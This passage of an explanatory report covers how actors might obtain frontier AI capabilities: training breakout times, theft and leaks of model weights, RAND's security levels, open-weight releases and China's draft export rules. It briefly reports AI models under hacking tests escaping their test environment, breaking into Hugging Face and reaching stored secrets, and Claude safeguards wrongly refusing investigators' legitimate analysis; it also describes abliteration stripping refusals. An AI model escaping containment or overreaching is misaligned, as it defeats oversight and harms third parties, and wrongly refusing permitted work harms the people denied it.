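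| When the run starts | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,447 | 1,447 | 1,447 |
| In one year | 723 | 482 | 241 |
| In two years | 362 | 161 | 40 |
| In three years | 181 | 54 | 7 |

After three years, the training run takes six months if algorithmic progress is at the slow end of the range and one week if it is at the fast end. By then, this uncertainty affects the estimate more than a tenfold error in the chip count would.

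The actor also has to get hold of the improvements, and developers keep some of them secret. *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that some innovations, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, save more on large runs than on small ones. An actor with few chips may therefore see slower progress than average.

These rates also show that nobody should start the four-year run. If the actor waits, it loses time at the beginning but can then use better methods. It should keep waiting as long as one more month of delay takes more than a month off the run. If the computation falls by a factor g each year, the best moment to start is when the run would last

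$$\frac{1}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

With g = 3, that is about 11 months. The actor with 10,000 chips would wait 16 months, train for 11, and finish in about two years and three months. With g = 2 it would finish in about 2.9 years, and with g = 6 in about 1.7. Four years therefore overestimates its breakout time, provided it can get the new methods and is willing to wait.

Epoch uses similar reasoning to estimate the longest training run worth doing. It also accounts for improving hardware, because a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year. With a combined factor of about 4, the formula gives Epoch's central estimate of 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14 months.

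Algorithmic progress weakens limits on the size of training runs for the same reason. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time their draft treaty came into force. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as chips.

The older a capability is, the less an actor with a moderate number of chips gains by stealing a model that has it. If a dangerous capability first appeared three years ago, a copy saves an actor with 10,000 chips between a week and six months on the main training run, whereas it would once have saved years.

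The newest capability is different, because nobody has yet had time to find a cheaper way to reach it. Frontier developers use better methods to build stronger models instead of shrinking their training runs. Epoch finds that the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, and that the time spent training them has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A copy therefore saves the most on the day the developer finishes the model.

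How quickly the saving then shrinks depends on how many chips the actor has. An actor with 100 chips would need almost 400 years for the run in the example. After three years of threefold annual progress, it would still need nearly 15 years, and after five years of such progress, about 20 months. For an actor that small, even a copy of a fairly old model can replace years of training.

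## Theft and leaks of model weights

Copying a model saves an actor the most when the model is new, and only a few companies hold the newest weights. Whether anyone else can get a copy that early depends on how well these companies protect the weights while constantly using them.

### Why the file is hard to guard

A developer that sells access to a model can't keep the weights offline. To answer customers at any hour, the developer loads them into the memory of many machines, often in several data centres, and those machines have to send answers over the internet. Encryption protects the stored file, but the chips compute on decrypted numbers, so a usable copy exists in memory whenever the model is running.

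Employees need access to the weights too, because researchers fine-tune the model and study its inner workings, and engineers keep it running. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that plans protection against the strongest attackers. In her conference talk *Security* (2025), she said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though she expected developers to confine them to data centres over time.

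Restrictions also slow the developer down. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, notes in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Such a company could not sustain a measure that halved the pace of its research or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a rival. Brundage says that companies therefore tighten security gradually, and only as much as they think they can without falling too far behind.

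Weights are still easier to protect than most of what a developer knows. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture, and that many colleagues need to know it. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, and most people who work with a model, including most researchers, need only its outputs.

A developer can use the size of the file against a thief by limiting how fast data may leave the building. Suppose it wants a one-terabyte file to take at least a year to get out. The outgoing connection could then carry no more than

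$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{3.15 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}} \approx 250{,}000 \text{ bits per second}$$

A limit of about 32 kilobytes per second on outgoing data allows some 5,000 English words per second. That is enough for about 260 people reading answers at 20 words a second, so a research team could work under it. A service with a million people reading at once sends out a terabyte of text every 2.3 hours. A limit low enough to stop a theft would shut that service down, so its developer has to check what data is leaving as well as how much.

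### RAND's list of attacks and its five levels

Most discussion of the subject uses the framework in RAND's report. Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and searched the public record for attacks on other computer systems. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to obtain a model's weights, and sorted them into nine groups.

| Group | Attack vectors | What it covers |
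|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Getting hold of real users' logins and permissions |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Attacking the system that checks logins |
| Bypassing security | 3 | Finding a less protected copy or entrance |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, and rebuilding a model from its answers |
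| Access to closed networks and signals | 3 | Eavesdropping, and reading what equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from an unauthorised visit to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised suppliers of code, equipment or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, or placing an agent among job applicants |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these attack methods against real targets, though seldom to steal AI models. Strong protection against one group of methods does little against the others, so a developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

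RAND sorts attackers into five grades by their money, skill, staff and existing access. Each of its security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a developer would need against one grade of attacker.

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professionals who look for easy targets.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies.
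- SL5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations.

To connect the attacks with the levels, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation of each grade was to succeed with each attack. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, and they counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. RAND then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which attackers could realistically carry out the attack it guards against. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably out of reach for the three weaker grades but feasible for state agencies, which is one reason SL4 and SL5 require much more than SL3.

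The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND describes the results as a centre of mass of opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, and agreed that insiders were a serious danger. They disagreed most about what the strongest states can do, which matters most for SL4 and SL5.

RAND thinks its scores are more likely to be too low than too high, partly because states don't pay the full price of each attack. A criminal group might have to spend $500,000 to buy or develop a way into a widely used program, while an agency that already has one from earlier work can reuse it for much less. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret. Developers would have a much harder time protecting their weights from intelligence services that use state power against organisations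 in their own country.

### Where developers stand

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were still much lower. She based this on her contact with the companies, none of which publishes a rating. The estimate is now well over a year old.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar picture from public documents. The report is by over 100 experts, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Some developers had committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public commitment on security. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be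 unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Anthropic's 2025 standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered attacks by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known methods. It did not cover states that develop new methods for a chosen target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against those states later, especially if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

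On 29 April 2026, Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine American AI companies about the security of their model weights (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They asked each company how many people have privileged access to the weights, how that number has changed, whether the company believes it can robustly secure the weights against Chinese attackers, and whether it would tell the government about a suspected theft. They requested replies by 26 May. An outsider would need this information to place a company on RAND's scale, and it was apparently not public.

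### What SL5 would take

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026), is the most detailed plan for SL5. They plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief are among the contributors acknowledged in the draft, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

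A developer would have to disconnect its internal network entirely from the internet. It would keep the weights in more isolated areas of that network, called weight enclaves, each within a single building. Only code that the developer had tested and signed could run there. Physical limits on the outgoing connection would stop anyone from sending out the weights even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks.

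Such a network has no connection through which customers could use the model. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and they argue that the company would earn more by using such a model internally than by selling it as a product. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open problem whether a developer could keep running inference at all at SL5. As drafted, the standard suits models that are not yet on sale. A company that wanted to sell access to its best model would have to accept weaker protection or find another design.

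SL5 also calls for changes to the chips, which would have to decrypt the weights only inside themselves, keep the host computer from reading their memory, and resist someone who physically opens them. Protecting data while it is in use is called confidential computing. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that, by all accounts, the available versions did not scale to production-size models. A year later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps: memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on a separate processor, and the makers of commercial chips do not design for physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI developers have to press chip makers for them while a chip is still being designed.

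The draft sets five levels of vetting and monitoring for employees and would require two people to approve any critical operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough, because it lacks a government's powers. But Thiergart says government clearances would be too slow, and a large share of the technical staff at American developers are not US citizens. Brundage thinks requiring clearances for everyone could destroy the lead that the security is supposed to protect.

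Bengio and colleagues expect that a coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly soon, but that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so even if the work stays on schedule, SL5 would become available at about the time the companies first needed it.

Two problems may have no good solution yet. Nobody can reliably detect hidden attacks in the outside data that developers feed into their systems, and it is unclear whether any long-distance network connection can withstand an attack by a state. If none can, developers could hardly train one model across several sites, because the sites exchange far too much data to carry on disks.

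For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The top choice suggests that these leaders don't expect companies to stop states by technical means alone. Three of the people behind the study work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and its staff helped design the interviews. That is a reason for caution about the study's calls for more testing and auditing, but less so about its results on deterrence or chip design, which Irregular doesn't sell.

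### How LLaMA and Miqu got out

The two best-known leaks of language models did not require anyone to break into the developer's systems. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models. Meta did not publish the weights, but sent them to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March, about a week later, a link to all four models appeared on the message board 4chan. The source was probably someone with approved access, though nobody has publicly established who.

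The link used a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Together, the four models had about 118 billion weights, or some 236 gigabytes at two bytes each. A home connection of 100 megabits per second could download them in a little over five hours. Within another week, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop.

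Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies of the leaked LLaMA weights or tools for downloading them. Some sites complied, but copies remained available through file sharing, and Meta had no way to recall them. The company said it would keep giving researchers access. In June 2023, two US senators wrote to its chief executive to ask how the leak had happened. The leak soon mattered less to Meta, because in July it published LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to download.

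The other leak began on 28 January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Users noticed that it performed unusually well and that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. Mensch did not demand that the site remove the model, and jokingly suggested that the poster credit Mistral.

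According to Mensch, the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its files. A different mark for each customer would show whose copy had leaked. This can deter customers from being careless, but it doesn't recover the leaked file.

RAND counts at least one, "and arguably two", irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The arguable case is presumably Miqu, because Mistral already considered that model old. As of October 2026, no comparable leak of a leading closed model seems to have happened since.

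Better security at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented either leak, because each developer had already given the file to someone else. RAND's levels measure how well a developer protects its own systems, but once others have copies, the safety of the weights depends on the least careful holder.

### The record of thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of someone stealing model weights, but they noted other break-ins at leading AI companies, such as one into Microsoft's email systems.

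No theft of a frontier model's weights has been confirmed, but at least one smaller case comes close. In October 2022 NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, said that someone had broken into its code repositories. Files that then circulated online included the weights of its image generator. The company mentioned only software and source code in its statement, so it confirmed the break-in but not the loss of the weights.

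In the best-known court case about stolen AI secrets, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology, including how its AI data centres work. The documents could help a rival train models, but they do not contain a trained model.

Around 1 October 2026, Alexandra Alper of Reuters wrote that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights, rather than none, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a machine translation of her report. This does not necessarily mean that a new theft had come to light. "Few" may be loose wording, or it may include incidents like NovelAI's or the leaks.

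Alper reported on letters that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, sent to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI "with a single click", and that a theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment.

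The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence about how many there have been. A developer may never notice a theft, or may notice it and prefer to keep quiet. Brundage points out that a company can get hacked without the public ever finding out. A state that has stolen weights gains nothing by announcing it. RAND says that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

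A small calculation shows how weak the evidence is. If each theft has a probability p of becoming public, the probability that n thefts all stay hidden is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If one theft in ten became public, five thefts would have a 59% chance of all staying hidden, and it would take 29 thefts for that chance to fall below 5%. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but if the true share is close to it, the absence of publicly known thefts does little to show whether there have been none or several.

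A leak that spreads becomes public, so the short list of known leaks is probably close to complete for leading models. The public record is therefore good evidence of how often closed frontier models become available to everyone, but it provides very little evidence of how often a single government obtains one, because a government can keep a theft secret.

### The dispute over how likely theft is

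Yusuf Mahmood told Khanna's committee in April that current protection for weights is probably insufficient (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026). Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He considers compromised employees and break-ins the most serious dangers, and thinks they make each other worse because an insider can guide hackers and help hide their traces. As evidence he cites Ding's conviction, a Chinese group's deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, and Chinese hackers' entry into American broadband networks.

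Mahmood's boldest claim, that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights, comes from an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. The insiders may be right, but they are anonymous, nobody can check what they based their belief on, and a belief is not a documented theft. The rest of Mahmood's evidence shows that Chinese actors want American AI technology and can break into well-defended companies, but not that they have any company's weights.

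Some weak evidence suggests that model weights are not stolen often. According to Mahmood, Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models for distillation. A developer that had Anthropic's weights could have generated such answers on its own chips, so these developers probably lacked the weights, at least for the models they were querying. A Chinese intelligence agency might still have had a copy and not shared it with them.

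The title of Brundage's essay overstates his disagreement with Mahmood. He accepts that the companies' current measures won't stop sophisticated states, and he doesn't estimate how likely a theft is. He argues against the view that nobody can protect AI systems from states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He thinks developers could protect the weights of their most important models with acceptable tradeoffs if they didn't try to protect everything else equally well.

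He notes that few people need direct access to the weights, so a developer could keep them behind connections that allow only approved kinds of requests and answers, and require several people to sign off before anyone can move the file. Security has worked elsewhere when enough was at stake. Nobody has used a stolen nuclear weapon, and companies routinely protect the secret keys that secure internet connections depend on. He also wants governments and companies to develop the tools together, so that no single developer bears the whole cost.

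These examples only partly support Brundage. A secret key is a tiny file that stays inside one guarded device, and a warhead sits in storage for years, whereas a popular model runs on thousands of chips all day. Brundage answers that nuclear weapons also have to be available at any moment, and that their owners managed to secure them anyway. But that took billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years, and AI companies are trying to secure their models while new models and data centres arrive every few months.

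Brundage's goal is to make stealing weights much more expensive than recreating them. That would be hard for the newest models, because copying one probably saves billions of dollars, while RAND's strongest attacker has a budget of up to $1 billion and already owns many of the tools. As developers spend more on each model, theft becomes more worthwhile, so defences have to make it more expensive. The comparison also applies only to thieves that could train the model themselves. An actor that can't get enough chips at a price it could pay has no cheaper alternative to theft.

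In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the models also reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. An attacker using such models may need far fewer skilled people than RAND's grades assume, so protection that would have stopped a criminal group in 2024 may not stop one now.

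For now, states with strong intelligence services are best able to steal frontier weights. Some of them, such as China, also have many chips, so a theft would mainly save them time. North Korea has little AI industry and, judging by its chips, is far from training a frontier model. But RAND cites an estimate that it spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and one successful theft could give it a frontier model's weights.

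## Open release and licensed transfer

An actor that can't steal the newest weights can often download slightly older ones for free. Several developers, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of some of their best models. Developers also provide weights to selected customers under contract, which is similar to selling a finished weapon.

### What an open release hands over

A release usually consists of the weights, a licence, and enough code to run the model. Z.ai, a Beijing company, published its model GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets people use, change and resell the model almost without conditions. Other licences are stricter, and open weights don't always come with the right to modify the model or pass it on (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).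 Such terms matter to companies worried about lawsuits but won't hold back an intelligence service or a criminal group.

Developers who release a model's weights rarely publish its training data. Most leading Chinese developers also withhold their training code and data-preparation tools, according to ChinaTalk's newsletter analysis *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Someone who downloads the weights can therefore run and fine-tune the model but can't repeat its training, much like a thief who stole only the weights.

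*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over users and can no longer repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. This permanence appeals to ordinary users because no provider can change or discontinue a model they depend on. Their data also never leaves their own computers.

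Refusals that the developer trained into the model don't last long either. People remove them by abliteration, which alters the weights so that the model stops declining requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Z.ai had planned to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but the security company Irregular found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

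### The open models of late 2026

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest open models, with more than two trillion weights. Moonshot offered it to customers on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for later that month. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model's hacking ability for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

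One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the other test, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts.

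GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic makes available only to vetted organisations. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified these scores. In a later test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 harder scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

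Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and changed only the later training. GLM-5.2 had scored 24% on ExploitBench when the two institutes tested it. Differences between their set-up and Z.ai's may explain part of the increase from 24% to 54.4%, but the increase still suggests that post-training can add a lot of hacking ability to weights that are already public. Most people who download a model don't have engineers or chips comparable to Z.ai's, though a state might have both.

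The size of GLM-5.3 is uncertain. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts it at 320 billion weights, while ChinaTalk says that Z.ai has a model near or above one trillion, though that may be a different model. ChinaTalk puts the largest models from DeepSeek, which makes V4-Pro, and Xiaomi, which makes MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at about one to two trillion. Going by its name, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion at a time. V4-Pro is the cheapest to run of the models AISI tested. One attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $1.19 in computing at DeepSeek's listed prices, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

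### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates of the lag come from scoring an open model, finding the earliest closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between their release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several public tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

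The testers measure different things. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the lag since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general capability index. Epoch also has a hacking index, which it applied to GLM-5.3 in October (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security training and others for specialists with over ten years' experience. It also ran longer simulated attacks. CAISI (2026) tests both general and hacking ability.

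| Published | By | Open model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| 29 May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
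| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| After August 2026 | NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| 16 October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

(NIST is the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs.)

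Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. CAISI's May estimate of eight months is for DeepSeek V4-Pro alone, while Edwards and Emberson follow whichever open model is best at the time. But the choice of model can't explain why NIST and Epoch disagree about GLM-5.3's hacking ability. They must have used different tests or compared it with different closed models, so such estimates seem uncertain by at least two or three months.

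Public benchmarks probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. If that held for Epoch's average, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four. The private figures may overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a worse version than the developer does. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

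It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. But Edwards and Emberson found a small increase from Epoch's previous estimate, which was three months in October 2025.

### What a lag in months leaves out

Open models that lag the best closed ones by four months can still be considerably less capable. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. In Epoch's index, the average difference between open and closed models was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months later. Closed models sometimes improve in jumps, and right after a jump the difference in ability can be large while the lag in months is still short.

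AISI saw such a jump in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking it had recorded. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from before the jump, but warns that this doesn't predict how soon open models will make a similar gain. Kimi K3 had not caught up by July. GLM-5.3's scores in August suggest that open models had closed much of the gap in finding flaws but less of the gap in exploiting them.

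Average scores can also hide how dangerous an unreliable model is. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who can keep trying has a

$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$$

chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. One success in ten is thin evidence for the true rate, and the simulation has no defenders. In a real network, the early failures might give the attacker away. Against poorly watched targets, though, a model that usually fails can be almost as useful as one that usually succeeds.

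Safeguards also complicate the comparison, because the two institutes switched them off in the American models to measure full ability, while ordinary customers get versions with safeguards on. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Claude models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators analyse the attack because the safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking. The investigators used open models instead. Similarly, if closed developers would refuse or ban an attacker, the best model it can use may be an open one, even though better closed models exist.

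### Waiting instead of training

As long as developers keep publishing weights, an actor with no training chips can get most of the recent capabilities by waiting. Its breakout time for a capability the best closed models already have is roughly the lag between closed and open models, plus the time it needs to set up the download.

In the earlier example, an actor with 10,000 chips needed about 27 months to reach the capability of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, including time spent waiting for better methods. With a lag of four to eight months, the actor could download a model that capable at least a year and a half sooner. An actor with no training chips could download the same model on the same day.

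An actor needs many chips before training becomes faster than waiting. To finish that run in four months, it would need about 119,000 chips at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. Chinese developers seem to need much less computation. According to Epoch's estimates, as cited by ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which some 4,800 chips could do in four months. The 4,800 figure applies only to an actor that already has equally good methods and data, and it excludes all experiments. Some of the efficiency may also come from training on the answers of closed models.

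The actual wait depends on how often new models come out. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and the weights of GLM-5.3 about ten weeks later. If each release matches closed models from four months earlier, the best open model's lag grows from four months at release to over six months just before the next one.

According to AISI, organisations with access to the best closed models can use the same interval to find and fix their own weaknesses before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. If developers stopped publishing open models, the interval would grow by a month every month, but the models already published would stay in circulation, along with any dangerous capabilities they have.

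### China's draft export rules

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the supply depends heavily on the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all.

Although people often describe the draft as an export ban, it would not ban the export of frontier weights. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what it would ban in AI. That includes technology for generating malicious code that adapts to avoid detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and models trained on what China classes as "core data". For the weights of other powerful models, a company would need a licence if the model meets any one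 of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max pass the second, but a developer could stay below it by building a slightly smaller model. The third condition is the broadest, because rankings differ and a top-ten place on a single measure might be enough. It would probably cover any open model that caught up with the frontier.

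The draft exempts technology that is already public, so nobody would need permission to pass on GLM-5.3. A developer would need a licence to upload a new model, because it isn't public yet. The commerce ministry has said that these licences would be automatic for open-source releases, so a company could export almost as soon as it files. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted the ministry's answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

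Registration is already compulsory while the ministries work on the final version. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an account run by Chinese state television reported six days after the announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing deals abroad. The report is consistent with the ministry's promise, though state media have an interest in making the procedure look easy.

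The ministry mainly cites safety. It says terrorists or other hostile groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure, and that it wants to prevent this while supporting open-source work. ChinaTalk sees leverage over other countries as a second purpose. The catalogue has given Beijing such leverage for years by mainly listing technologies they depend on, such as rare-earth processing. Either purpose would give the government a reason to restrict automatic licensing later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal on 3 December, more than two weeks after the consultation closed.

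### Developers that hold back

Some companies became more cautious before the rules were final. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. This matters more than a smaller company withholding a model would, because Qwen has been among the most downloaded families of open models. Ding and Anderson connect the change with the government's proposal, but Alibaba may also want to earn more from access to its best model.

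The others face that temptation too. Z.ai made only $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to CAISI, but its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Investors have evidently been willing to back a company that gives its main product away. They may be less patient if a rival that doesn't release its weights starts earning much more.

Other Chinese developers still released new models but weakened them first. Tencent reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both had reason for concern, since researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

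Leaving hacking material out of a model's training should hold up better than training the model to refuse, because someone who removes the refusals would still have a model with little hacking knowledge. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, considers this a good compromise but not a perfect one. A determined user might add the missing skills through further training, which is how Z.ai says GLM-5.3 gained its hacking skills from an existing base model. That would take data, skill and chips, so releasing a model without hacking skills would deter amateurs more than states.

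### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged that open models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that they make advanced AI more widely available, let outsiders examine them for flaws, and give defenders tools as good as the ones attackers have. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it similarly argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain widely used software shouldn't depend on a few closed companies for the best defensive tools.

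Anthropic did not sign. In a reply a few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that openness helps people build safeguards and thought it at least as likely to make the job harder, according to CBS News. Anthropic can cite its own practice in support. When it found that people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, it banned the accounts and reported them, which nobody could have done if the model had been running on the users' own machines.

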